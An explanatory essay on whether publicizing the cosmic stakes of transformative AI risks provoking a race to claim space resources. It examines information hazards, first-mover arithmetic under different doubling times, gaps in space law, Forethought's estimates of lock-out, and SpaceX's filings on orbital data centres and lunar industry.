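# Whether publicizing the cosmic stakes of transformative AI could provoke a race to claim space

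## The worry and where it comes from

Transformative AI means AI that can do most research and industrial work, and so speed up technological and economic change many times over. Some researchers who expect it also expect it to open the solar system to heavy industry within years, and they suspect that whoever starts first could keep the lead permanently. Whether they should publicize these views is a separate question. Publicity might build support for rules that limit early claims to space, but it might also convince a government or company that space is worth claiming and that a rival is about to claim it.

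Jordan Stone faced a small, concrete version of this question. His background is in astrobiology research at Imperial College London, and Forethought, a research organisation that works on preparing for rapid AI progress, lists him as a visiting scholar. On 30 November 2025 he posted an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in which he guessed that a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would take between 20 and 60 years to build. A reader asked where the numbers came from.

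Stone, who writes there as JordanStone, answered that he had started from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which machines dismantle the planet Mercury for material and finish a swarm in about 36 years. He had rebuilt their model, then tried asteroids in place of Mercury, moved the swarm closer to the Sun, accounted for refining materials, and varied the time needed to make each collector, since he thought the original five years was too long. He based most of his range on that work. He would not publish it because he had not finished and was unsure how to handle the information hazard (a risk that arises from spreading true information) in arguing that Dyson swarms are easier to build than people had thought. He conceded that readers should therefore take the range as his subjective opinion.

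Publishing the model would have let other people find its mistakes, but it would also have given a worked comparison of building methods to anyone who wanted the fastest one. Withholding it left a striking number in public without any supporting work that sceptics could check.

### Why AI brings space into the argument

People are the expensive part of working in space. A mine or factory with a crew needs air, water, food, radiation shielding and a way home. Nearly all of that has to be launched from Earth, so the site can grow no faster than the launches that supply it. Without a crew, most of those launches are unnecessary.

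*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on why no alien civilisation has made itself visible, lists what the machines would have to manage on their own:

- planning and risk management over long periods without constant human supervision;
- construction, maintenance, scavenging and some self-repair by robots;
- turning local ice, metals and loose surface rock into useful supplies;
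- making or refurbishing at least some critical parts, including parts for computers;
- running computers for centuries on local energy;
- launching probes to nearby stars with a fair chance of arrival.

Industry that stayed inside the solar system wouldn't need the last item, and probably wouldn't need computers that run for centuries. The paper accepts that such an industry might be messy and slow and might often fail. It would still cross the threshold once it could expand without people on site or supplies from the home planet.

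The next step is self-replicating industry, in which automated machines make more of themselves from local material and energy, so that capacity doubles at regular intervals. An industry that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty. But a factory that mines its own iron and imports its chips can grow only as fast as the chips arrive. The fourth item on the list above, which specifies only "at least some" parts, therefore falls short of full replication.

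Growth of that kind needs energy, and Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's output. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d, about 149.6 million kilometres, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth intercepts only the light that falls on a disc of area πr², where r is its radius of 6,371 kilometres. Its share is therefore (r/2d)², about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Since 2.2 billion is close to 2³¹, an industry that already used all the sunlight reaching Earth could double about 31 more times before it used everything the Sun gives off. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that a civilisation might build around its star to capture that output. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) explains that a rigid shell would be unstable and mechanically impossible, which is why later writers prefer a swarm of separate collectors. In that paper's scheme,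 exponential growth has to move on to other stars once it uses the Sun's full output.

None of the physics is new, but AI changes how soon people might develop space. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort AI systems could supply would, on the trends they extrapolate, multiply by at least 25 each year. Once AI's share rivals the human share, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate, and they argue that a century's worth of technological progress would then fit into less than ten years. They expect a rapid expansion of physical industry to follow. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the same forum as Stone's, applies this to space, arguing that a reader who thought it plausible that people would develop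 space this century should now think it plausible within two decades.

That essay also states the message most briefly: "Whomever gets to space first will gain control over vast resources." The author fears that one set of values would become permanent, but without that fear, the same sentence could be used to pitch investors. It combines two ideas that are easier to judge separately. The first is the claim of cosmic stakes, that almost all the energy and matter people could ever use lies beyond Earth and that the decisions about who gets it may come early. The second is first-mover advantage, meaning what an actor gains by starting before its rivals compared with starting when they do. Both are needed to give anyone a reason to hurry, and the stakes could be enormous but the advantage slight if latecomers could catch up or if there were plenty for everyone.

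### What the law forbids and leaves open

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars any nation from appropriating outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies, whether by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It also makes governments responsible for their companies' activities there. It does not settle who owns extracted material. A 2015 United States statute lets American citizens own what they mine, and the Artemis Accords, principles that the United States has asked its partners to sign, tend to support that position, but some lawyers read the treaty as forbidding such ownership. The treaty does not address how much sunlight one party may collect, or how large a fleet of collectors must be to count as occupation. In a 2026 review of emerging technologies, researchers at Stanford report a concern that nations might simply ignore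 the ban on claiming the Moon.

So the treaty does not plainly prohibit every form of pre-emptive claim, in which an actor takes or occupies space resources early, mainly to stop others from having them. Those seeking to close this gap want some kind of restraint agreement, meaning a treaty, shared policy or norm under which actors hold back from large-scale claims until they have met agreed conditions. The basic case for publicity is that nobody will negotiate such an agreement about a danger they have never heard of.

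### How a true statement can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined Stone's term, information hazard, in *Information Hazards* as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several ways the information can spread. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a capable reader can work out the rest; his example is using fission to make a bomb. In an attention hazard, the harm comes from making people notice something already publicly available.

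The reasoning behind that last category matters most for space. Bostrom argues that someone looking for a way to do harm must search through a vast number of possible methods, and that public discussion of the most potent ones shortens the search. He therefore rejects the inference that an idea already in print can do no further damage. A ministry or company deciding what to fund faces a similar search, even if it intends no harm. Dyson's proposal has been in print since 1960 and the Armstrong and Sandberg paper since 2013, so if publicity is dangerous here, most of the danger must come from drawing attention to ideas that are already public.

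Judged by these categories, Stone held back little. He kept his model private, and that model, which compared asteroids with Mercury and estimated build times, comes nearest to a data hazard. But his reply disclosed the idea that a swarm might be easier to build than the literature assumed, since he gave it as his reason for silence. Later in the same discussion, he guessed that machines might turn asteroid material into collectors in days or weeks, where the 2013 paper had assumed years. He also listed circumstances in which a weaker country could overtake a stronger one by building in space, such as working slowly and stealthily from equipment it already had there. The essay had also been inviting attention from the start.

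Announcing that one is withholding something is also risky. Bostrom observes that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Stone's forum comment was far less conspicuous than a government ban, and there is no sign that it attracted anyone's interest. But an author who wants to keep a result quiet does better not to mention it, which is hard when someone publicly asks for evidence.

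Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but a mistaken claim that the first country into space wins everything could start a race just as well as a correct one, and it would have fewer benefits to set against the harm. He also declined to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the good that knowledge does. His typology helps an author see what might go wrong with a publication, but the author still has to judge whether to publish.

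### Who has raised the worry

The clearest early statement of the worry concerns fast growth in general and doesn't focus on space. In January 2024, Lukas Finnveden published Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research projects on governing a period of explosive technological growth. The first project was to examine the case that such growth is likely and dangerous, and to publish the result. He cautioned that a persuasive case could lead people to try harder to achieve this growth, and in particular to achieve it before others, which would leave everyone less time to prepare. This is backfire risk, the chance that warning of a danger causes or hastens it.

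Finnveden did not think the concern crazy, but he noted that the world might already know enough to compete and too little to be frightened. He concluded that, on balance, it was better for people to see what was coming than to stumble into it blindly. He called this his current take and did not estimate the size of either effect. His list of projects includes setting out the case in a more accessible and vivid form, although Bostrom lists vividness as a hazard because a vivid account can provoke reactions that a dry one may not. The next project on the list would pair the warning with a convincing picture of how everyone could get what they want by coordinating, so that fewer people would see a reason for "racing and grabbing for power".

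MacAskill and Moorhouse extended the argument to space in a March 2025 paper. They list races to grab offworld resources among the challenges that fast AI progress would bring. They recommend starting work now on a legal framework for property claims in space, and raising awareness of each challenge so that decision-makers need less time to catch up when it matters. MacAskill returned to the subject in *How to make the future better*, where the first of his two reasons for caring about space governance is the ability to grab unowned resources in the solar system. Both writers treat awareness as part of the remedy for such a race, but Stone hesitated, suspecting that awareness might also encourage one.

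The reader who had questioned Stone's numbers was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who comments as kokotajlod. After hearing Stone's explanation, he replied that he did not think the matter was "infohazardous at all", because anyone with machines able to build a swarm would already be racing to expand their economy on Earth. This is a serious objection, but it concerns actors who already have the technology. It applies less to those still deciding, years earlier, whether to fund its development, who are the people a publication today could reach. Stone thanked him for useful feedback, and neither man discussed the hazard further.

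The subject has become more public since then. On 10 November 2026, Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) announced a podcast episode in which Avi Parrack, who had worked there on AI and space, and Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow, discuss first-mover advantages in a race to industrialise the solar system. The published outline extends to scarce orbital slots, the benefit of using mass that doesn't have to be launched from Earth, and how these issues could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens. Anyone now considering whether to raise the topic is deciding how much to add to an existing public discussion.

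Very little has been written about this worry, despite its large supposed consequences. Finnveden gave it a short paragraph, Stone half a sentence, and Kokotajlo a single line before he turned to economics. There seems to be no public full-length treatment of the space version. One possible reason, suggested by Bostrom, is that able researchers may avoid topics that also attract cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. Star-sized machinery is surely such a topic. Another possible explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that people who thought the matter through and decided it was dangerous would have had good reason not to publish. That alone may make the published opinions lean towards openness.

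## What the message claims and how much of it is true

The message that whoever gets to space first will control vast resources rests on five claims: the resources in space are enormous, industry could reach them soon after transformative AI arrives, industrial growth in space would compound, a small lead would become permanent, and current law does not clearly stop anyone from trying. Most of the urgency comes from the claim about a permanent lead.

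The claims differ in how much they would teach someone who wanted to move first.

| Claim | What a would-be first mover would learn | How new it is |
|---|---|---|
| The prize is huge | Almost all usable energy and matter lies off Earth | Common knowledge |
| Industry could reach it soon after transformative AI | Planning could start now instead of next century | A matter of emphasis; the published dates are guesses |
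| Growth compounds | An early start can be worth more than a large budget | The arithmetic is common knowledge; a reliable doubling time would be new technical detail |
| A small lead becomes permanent | Waiting could mean losing for good | A matter of emphasis, and experts disagree; a tested model would be new technical detail |
| Current law does not clearly stop it | A claim might succeed before anyone agrees on rules | Common knowledge among space lawyers, a matter of emphasis for everyone else |

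A speech about cosmic stakes doesn't need the sensitive details, which are how fast machines could copy themselves from local rock, which part would slow the copying, and which method works best. Stone's model, which he kept private, addresses questions like these.

### The prize, the date and the law

The amount of energy available in space is a matter of basic astronomy. Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, goes through the figures in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. People now use about 10¹³ watts. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and Earth intercepts only a tiny share of the Sun's output. *Space governance*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, already tells readers that the scale of the accessible universe makes its use enormously important.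 No serious critic disputes that the energy is there, though it is worth nothing until someone builds machines that can use it.

The date is much less certain. Stone guessed in his 2025 essay that someone could start building a Dyson swarm between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) note in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, a Forethought paper, that today's space industry makes up about 0.6% of the world economy, and most of that is services such as communications and navigation. For the relevant industries, they cite market estimates of only about $3 billion for space mining, $1.5 billion for manufacturing in space and $790 million for solar power from space. One reader of Stone's essay compared the gap between today's researchers and a self-copying factory in deep space to that between a medieval blacksmith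 and a gigafactory. Even data centres in orbit, a far easier project, are unlikely to reach meaningful scale before 2030, according to another Forethought paper by Parrack and Moorhouse. They do think that cheap launches could eventually let orbital solar power undercut every energy source on the ground.

None of this refutes the claim, which is conditional. If AI could do most engineering, the present size of the industry would be a poor guide to how fast it could grow. But the date is then subject to all the uncertainty about AI, plus a good deal of its own, so any year named in a message is a guess.

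The legal claim holds up better. The Outer Space Treaty leaves a gap over mining, which the lawyer Peter Beshar called unsurprising on a podcast from Kratos, a defence and satellite company, because only a couple of countries had reached space when diplomats wrote it. He had seen data suggesting that there are now as many as 90 spacefaring nations. Newer agreements have not filled the gap. *One Small Step* (Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen, 2023) notes that the Artemis Accords do little to settle conflicts between scientific research and lunar mining, particularly over water ice near the poles. The Accords do endorse "safety zones", areas around a site where others should avoid interfering. A Georgia Tech article explains that critics fear a country could use these zones to keep others away from valuable ground and so effectively acquire territory.

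The Treaty also has no means of enforcement, as the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, points out. The American Foreign Policy Council (2024) ran a workshop exercise in which a private company claims land on the Moon. It chose this scenario partly because the ban on appropriation might not hold once companies had mining interests to defend.

Stone's essay goes further and calls building a swarm legal today. He reasons from precedent: a probe near the Sun already runs on sunlight, two missions have brought asteroid samples home with little protest, and American mining law supports the same conclusion. But those samples together weighed well under a kilogram. Governments that did not object to them have not agreed to let one company take the asteroid belt, and the Treaty's ban on appropriation still stands. The law does not clearly prohibit a swarm, but it is an exaggeration to say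 the law allows one, though a company's lawyers would be more tempted to make that claim.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two industries begin at the same size and both double every T years, but one begins L years before the other. When the leader has been running for t years, it has doubled t/T times and the follower (t − L)/T times. Dividing the first size by the second gives

ratio = 2^(L/T)

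and t has dropped out. The follower never catches up, but it never falls further behind in proportion either. Only the absolute gap keeps widening.

Everything then depends on how the lead compares with the doubling time:

| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 1-year lead | 4-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 | 4,096 | about 280 trillion |
| 8 months | 1.3 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 2 | 16 |
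| 5 years | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| 20 years (roughly the world economy now) | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.15 |

Shulman's much-repeated example uses the top row. He imagined a state releasing machines that double in number twelve times in a year, a 4,096-fold increase. By the time rivals a year behind had the same technology, the first state's robots might already be on the Moon and all the asteroids. He argued that rivals with so much less industrial equipment could not dislodge the robots, and that the gap in equipment could last indefinitely.

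The example depends on the doubling time. With a doubling time of five years, the same one-year lead would give a 15% advantage. Shulman did not derive the figure of twelve doublings a year from any design for a space factory. 80,000 Hours supports speeds of that order with evidence from biology. Some complex living things copy themselves in days, so a machine economy that took a few months might even be slow by comparison. This shows that fast copying is physically possible, but organisms live on food that other organisms have already assembled, while a factory on an asteroid would have to refine its own metals and make its own computer chips, or wait for deliveries.

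The formula also fails at the extremes. About 45 doublings would raise humanity's present energy use to the Sun's entire output, so an industry that started at today's scale could never reach the 280 trillion in the top right corner.

It also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If growth sped up as an industry got bigger, the leader would pull further ahead in relative as well as absolute terms. In a Forethought paper about AI research, where better AI helps to make better AI, Toby Ord found that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time each feedback cycle takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Industry that depends on mining, refining and assembly presumably can't meet that condition, although Ord also identifies forms of growth that are faster than exponential but don't approach infinity at a finite date.

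### Stone's estimate of the cost of catching up

Stone put the same idea in terms of money. In his essay, the first mover launches a set of solar collectors and uses their power to make more. Its collecting area grows to about 80 times what it launched after four years, and about 150 times after five. To catch up, a rival starting at either point would have to launch that many times as much as the leader did at first. If the leader had spent $500 million, Stone wrote, a rival four years behind would need $40 billion, and might be unable to build and launch that much equipment at all.

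These calculations make the generous assumptions that a rival pays as much per collector as the leader did, has no better collector to launch, and has to match the leader immediately. In practice, the rival could copy whatever had worked and might have cheaper rockets. The calculations also count time only from when the feedback starts, which leaves out the earlier years of development, when rivals could be working too. The $500 million figure was, in Stone's words, a random example, and nobody has shown that it would buy a functioning start.

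The multipliers also depend on a short doubling time. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every eight months. Growing from 80 to 150 in the fifth year means doubling about every thirteen months, so growth in the model was already slowing. Yet in the comments Stone described the five years that the 2013 paper allowed for making a collector as "essentially the doubling time". That cannot be the doubling time behind his multipliers, because a four-year lead would then give a ratio of only 1.7. Construction time differs from doubling time because, if each finished collector powers the making of many others, the total can double in much less time than it takes to build one. The figure of 80 should be quoted with its eight-month doubling time.

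Another reason Stone doubted that rivals would settle into stable shares of the sunlight is that collectors closer to the Sun shade those behind them. He concluded that the actor with the best design might win. That weakens the case for permanence, since someone who started later could easily have the best design.

### Why a lead might be short or might not last

Kokotajlo's objection that everyone with such machines would already be racing to grow on Earth also applies to the length of a lead. He accepted that a one-year gap would be decisive, and for that reason doubted that one would ever open. He compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. A short doubling time makes a given lead more valuable, but it also makes rivals less willing to allow one.

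The word "everyone" is the weak point, because countries might get the technology at different times, and one might hold back for safety while another did not. Shulman emphasized the second possibility. A state that delays risks facing rivals whose economies have become 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as large as its own, and a few permissive places are enough to start the growth. But he also thought the great powers might slow down considerably if they could agree on ways to limit each other's fear of a sudden military advantage.

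Growth on Earth might settle the contest before space mattered. By Shulman's figures, energy use on Earth could double about eleven times, from today's 10¹³ watts to a tenth of the incoming sunlight, which he treats as close to the most the planet can sustain. Beyond that, waste heat would make Earth uninhabitable. At twelve doublings a year, a leader would complete all eleven in eleven months, before a rival one year behind had begun. Another of Stone's readers similarly argued that if growth on Earth alone can give one country a decisive advantage, it is unclear how much space adds. Stone guessed that events on Earth would settle about 70% of the long-term future and competition within the solar system about 30%.

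Ceilings can also erase a lead, because a leader that reaches one stops growing while the follower keeps growing and catches up. The leader can avoid this only by finding somewhere else to expand, which is the best argument that space matters. Stone and colleagues reason that industry in space must eventually outgrow industry on Earth if growth continues, partly because of waste heat and partly because a square metre in certain orbits receives five to seven times as much usable solar energy as one on the ground. But space has bottlenecks too. Stone suspected that a scarce material, perhaps one needed for onboard computers, would limit the pace more than the time needed to make each collector, and a leader's lead would shrink while it waited for parts.

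A follower might also grow faster than the leader, in which case it could make up a lead in a slow expansion but perhaps not in a very fast one. If its doubling time were 10% shorter than the leader's, it would catch up once the leader had been growing for ten times the length of the lead, or ten years for a one-year lead. If the leader doubled about once a year, it would have doubled ten times by then, and nearly all of the Sun's output would still be unused. If it doubled every month, it would have needed 120 doublings, far more than the solar system can supply, so the race would have ended long before the follower caught up.

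Even in the very fast case, a "permanent" lead could still leave the follower with a vast amount of energy. Suppose both sides kept growing until they had used all the sunlight, and neither stopped the other. A leader 4,096 times as large as the follower would end up with nearly all of it. The follower would get one part in 4,097, which is still about 10 billion times as much energy as humanity uses today. The main danger to the follower is that such a dominant neighbour could take its share by force or prevent it from starting to expand.

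Secrecy could lengthen a lead, but it would be hard to keep. The reader who mentioned the blacksmith argued that closing the technological gap quickly would take a coordinated programme larger than Apollo, which would be conspicuous. Stone thought there was only about a 20% chance that anyone could conceal the early work, and even then not for long. Rivals who noticed could start their own programmes or object before the leader was out of reach.

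They might also learn quickly from what they saw. In *Fast Following*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Ryan (2026) argues that the lessons of modern war now spread within weeks, and that militaries should get better at copying and improving on proven innovations. This is only partly reassuring, because copying a battlefield method is far easier than copying an industry, and Ryan finds Western militaries slow even at the former. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, advise American space planners to ask of each move what kind it is, how long it lasts, what it is for and how adversaries will see it, rather than assume a general first-mover advantage.

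### Forethought's odds

The most careful public attempt to put numbers on all this is the October 2026 paper by Stone and colleagues. They ask whether a first mover could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which they define as enough power to dominate everyone else completely without effective opposition. They sort the possibilities into three cases:

- About 10% goes to a baseline case, in which the balance of power in space simply reflects the balance on Earth.
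- About 85% goes to a serious case, in which growth in space compounds into a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still recover.
- About 5% goes to a decisive case, in which the leader uses force to keep rivals out and so gains complete dominance.

Stone and colleagues look for ways the leader could lock others out. One, which they call soft lock-out, is to occupy scarce places, such as useful bands of orbits and the best sites on the Moon, without using force. The Hoover Institution likewise warns that the first country with a sustained lunar presence could claim the most valuable sites and potentially block competitors from them. Stone and colleagues estimate that soft lock-out would make a rival building a comparable presence in space for about $1 trillion pay roughly $49–73 billion extra, or 5–7%. The extra cost would be annoying, but it would not stop a government that had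 already decided to spend a trillion dollars.

Hard lock-out means using force to stop rivals from reaching space. The paper concentrates on launches because almost everything a newcomer needs must first leave Earth. A lead in launching therefore matters more than a lead in most other parts of the space industry, and it may already be lopsided. Forethought's podcast episode with Parrack and Davidson, *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

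According to the paper, the United States could afford to attempt such a blockade, but the probability of the decisive case is only 5%. In that case, the leader would have to keep the blockade working while rivals tried to overwhelm it, attacked it or threatened war on Earth, and meanwhile keep supplying its young space industry until that industry could outgrow the rest of the world. Politics might also prevent a blockade. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. An earlier Forethought study found that another method, deliberately filling Earth's orbits with debris, would be ineffective.

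These percentages are judgments. The three cases add up to 100%, but the decisive one covers only dominance achieved by forcibly locking others out, and the paper treats other routes to dominance through space as plausible. A leader whose machines doubled every month, for example, might not need to block anybody. The 5% is therefore not the total chance that someone wins everything in space.

Still, the paper is less alarming than what Stone wrote in November 2025, when he said that catching up with a swarm-builder might be impossible and that one actor could come to dominate the Sun's energy. Eleven months later, he and his co-authors thought a recoverable lead was by far the most likely result. Anyone campaigning on his earlier view would now be making a stronger claim than he does.

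### What an accurate message would say

The solar system offers billions of times as much energy as Earth receives, and transformative AI might let industry begin to use it within decades, though nobody has built anything of the kind. A head start of a year or more would matter a great deal if that industry doubled every few months, but hardly at all if it doubled every few years. One group that has studied the question expects a large lead that a strong rival could close, with a small chance of a decisive one. The law on claiming space is also unsettled.

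A briefing that describes a large lead from which followers can recover still gives countries a reason to hurry, because such a lead is well worth having. Governments will also interpret the briefing differently, because the follower that recovers in Forethought's serious case is well-resourced. A country with no rockets and little AI may see no practical difference between a recoverable lead and a permanent one.

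The exaggerated version, in which the first to arrive wins everything forever, is more dangerous because it overstates the one claim that makes waiting look fatal. It would also win less support for restraint. An official who traced the figure of 4,096 to its source would find that it depends on an assumed doubling time, and might then dismiss the sound parts of the argument too. And if a month's lead decided everything, a restraint agreement would look hopeless, because a country that cheated for a month would win before the others could respond. An agreement is safer to sign if rivals can recover from a lead, because they then have time to notice a breach and react.

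The formula supports restraint in another way that isn't apparent from the slogan. It depends only on the gap between starting dates, so a party that waits alone falls behind, but if every party waits ten years, their relative positions stay the same.

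## What governments and companies already know

Publicity can provoke only those who would not otherwise have noticed the stakes, so its danger depends on what capable governments and companies already believe. In August 2025, MacAskill wrote in *How to make the future better* that proposals for governing expansion into space might be popular and effective, but that the relevant parties do not discuss them seriously. He supposed this was because they thought very rapid expansion extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

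What a government or company already believes about space resources affects how soon it might pursue them. If it knows only that asteroids contain valuable metal, it can leave them to later generations. If it also thinks that the first arrivals will keep the best places, it has a reason to compete, though perhaps at the pace of an ordinary space programme. If it also expects AI to do the engineering within years, it might decide to start now.

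### What SpaceX has told regulators and investors

SpaceX, which by its own count has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a public notice issued in February by the American regulator that licenses satellite communications, repeats the company's description of the system as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization". FCC staff explained in a footnote that such a civilisation can use all the energy its star gives off, and cited the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's 1964 paper proposing the scale.

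SpaceX also asked to be exempt from the rules that normally require a licensee to launch on schedule and post a bond. Those rules discourage companies from reserving more than they will use. Without them, SpaceX could hold permission for a million satellites with no deadline for launching them, which looks a little like a pre-emptive claim. But SpaceX was not trying to keep others off its radio frequencies, since the satellites would communicate mainly by laser and it asked to use the frequencies without protection from interference.

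Days later, SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In a memo quoted by The Space Review, Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* quotes his longer-term plan, in which lunar factories would build AI satellites and a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher, would send them into deep space. He thought this could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year. The upper figure is about 50 times all the power people now use. At an xAI staff meeting, according to a transcript published by Gizmodo, Musk spoke of eventually capturing a millionth of the Sun's energy, then a thousandth, and maybe even a few percent.

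The two sets of figures are consistent only if the industry keeps growing. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and 1,000 terawatts is 10¹⁵ watts. Adding a steady 1,000 terawatts a year would take about 400,000 years to reach a millionth of the Sun's output and about four billion years to reach 1%. If capacity instead doubled every year from the first 1,000 terawatts, it would reach 1% in about 32 years. Musk's larger figures therefore require compounding growth, whether or not he calls it self-replicating industry. He has come close to using that term. Quartz reported that he had announced a shift of focus to a "self-growing city on the Moon", which he thought possible in less than ten years.

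A company can be sued over what it tells investors, so a prospectus is stronger evidence of its plans than remarks at a staff meeting. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, repeats most of the plan. SpaceX wants to build satellites on the Moon mostly from lunar material, creating what it calls "the first space-based industrial economy at scale". It names Kardashev II as the destination. It also claims that it gained at least a ten-year lead over the industry when it first landed a booster in 2015, and it expects its advantages to compound, making the lead larger and more durable. This is a commercial lead in rockets and satellites, and SpaceX does not claim that it would decide who gets the Sun's energy. Still, a competitor or a foreign ministry reading the prospectus would find a case for moving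 early, made by the company best placed to do so.

SpaceX is less explicit about AI shortening the timetable. Its prospectus treats AI mainly as a source of demand for space infrastructure, because computing needs more electricity than Earth's grids can easily supply and sunlight in orbit is nearly constant. SpaceX also expects AI to speed up space exploration and believes AI is rapidly approaching human cognitive ability. These are the premises of Forethought's argument, but SpaceX does not combine them into a forecast that AI researchers will fit a century of engineering into a decade. Its lunar factories would still import their chips from Earth, so their growth would depend on shipments. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* makes a fair complaint, since the prospectus states the company's goals but explains very little about how or when it would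 reach them.

### What SpaceX is paying for

SpaceX also warned investors that much of this may never work. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported the warning in April from an earlier version of the filing. By June, SpaceX was telling investors that some of its plans rely on technologies that do not exist, and that it might be impossible to say when a lunar economy would arrive. The company's spending and hardware are better evidence of what its managers believe than its promises or warnings. The promises help to sell shares, and the warnings satisfy securities law and protect the company from lawsuits, so neither is good evidence of those beliefs.

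| Plan | What SpaceX has said | Money | Hardware by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship, a reusable heavy rocket | 100 tonnes to orbit per flight | Over $15 billion so far, including $3 billion in 2025 | 12 test flights, no payload delivered to orbit yet |
| AI data centres | Start on Earth, then extend to orbit | $12.7 billion of capital spending on AI in 2025, and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 | About one gigawatt of computing on the ground |
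| AI satellites | Up to a million, with the first as early as 2028 | Included in the general plans for AI and satellites | None in orbit, though about 9,600 Starlink satellites provide experience |
| Lunar factories and a mass driver | Eventually hundreds of terawatts a year | Not named among the uses of the money from the share sale | None |
| Asteroid mining | A possible future market | Not named among the uses of the money from the share sale | None |

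The entries about the share sale come from SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a set of marketing materials for investors. The company planned to sell 555.6 million shares at $135 each, for a total of about $75 billion. It said it would spend the money on AI computing, rockets and launch sites, and larger satellite constellations, with anything left over for general purposes. General purposes could include early work on the Moon, and a lunar factory would first need a cheap heavy rocket. But SpaceX could justify all of this spending without expecting to industrialise the solar system.

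Even the nearer goal is far off. SpaceX eventually wants to put 100 gigawatts of computing into orbit each year, which it calculates would mean launching about a million tonnes. That is about 450 times the little over 2,200 tonnes it launched in 2025. At 100 tonnes a flight, it would take 10,000 Starship launches a year, or 27 a day. SpaceX says it could make money at much smaller volumes. Musk expects 1,000 terawatts a year from the Moon, which is 10,000 times the orbital goal.

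Musk's pay also suggests what the company takes seriously. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026), the board granted him a billion shares in January 2026. He receives all of them only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars. Fortune (2026) valued the award at $165 billion in June. The award costs shareholders nothing unless both things happen, so it is weak evidence that the board expects them. But it gives Musk a large personal stake in the project, and he controlled 85.1% of the votes before the share sale. A researcher's essay is unlikely to be what draws his attention to space resources.

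### Google, OpenAI and other companies

SpaceX's competitors in orbital computing include Google, Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin, and the start-up Starcloud, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research project to put its AI chips on solar-powered satellites linked by laser. It planned to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. Its engineers argued that orbital computing could compete on cost if launch prices fell below about $200 a kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s. The project is still a small experiment in Earth orbit, and Google's published case for it concerns the cost of electricity and doesn't depend on occupying space before anyone else.

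On a podcast in July 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wondered whether people might end up building a big Dyson sphere around the solar system because it made no sense to put so many data centres on Earth. This passing remark shows that the head of a leading AI company was familiar with the idea of using most of the Sun's output four months before Stone posted his essay, though it isn't evidence of a plan.

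These companies are also the most likely to work out the argument without help. Their managers already expect AI to take over much of research and are already looking for more energy than they can easily get on the ground, so they could easily see that automated research could speed up that search.

### What governments have written

Governments have treated space resources as valuable for at least a decade. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens transport, use and sell the space resources they recover, as long as they respect the country's international obligations. Congress stated in the act that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. MacAskill calls the American stance very permissive towards private extraction. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan had passed similar laws by 2021. The United States and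 seven partners signed the Artemis Accords in October 2020, affirming that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. More than 50 countries had signed by 2025, though not China or Russia.

A government can know for years that something is valuable and do almost nothing about it. Passing a law takes few resources, and this law did not produce a mining industry. The two best-known American asteroid-mining start-ups of the time, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, had both changed hands by early 2019 without mining anything.

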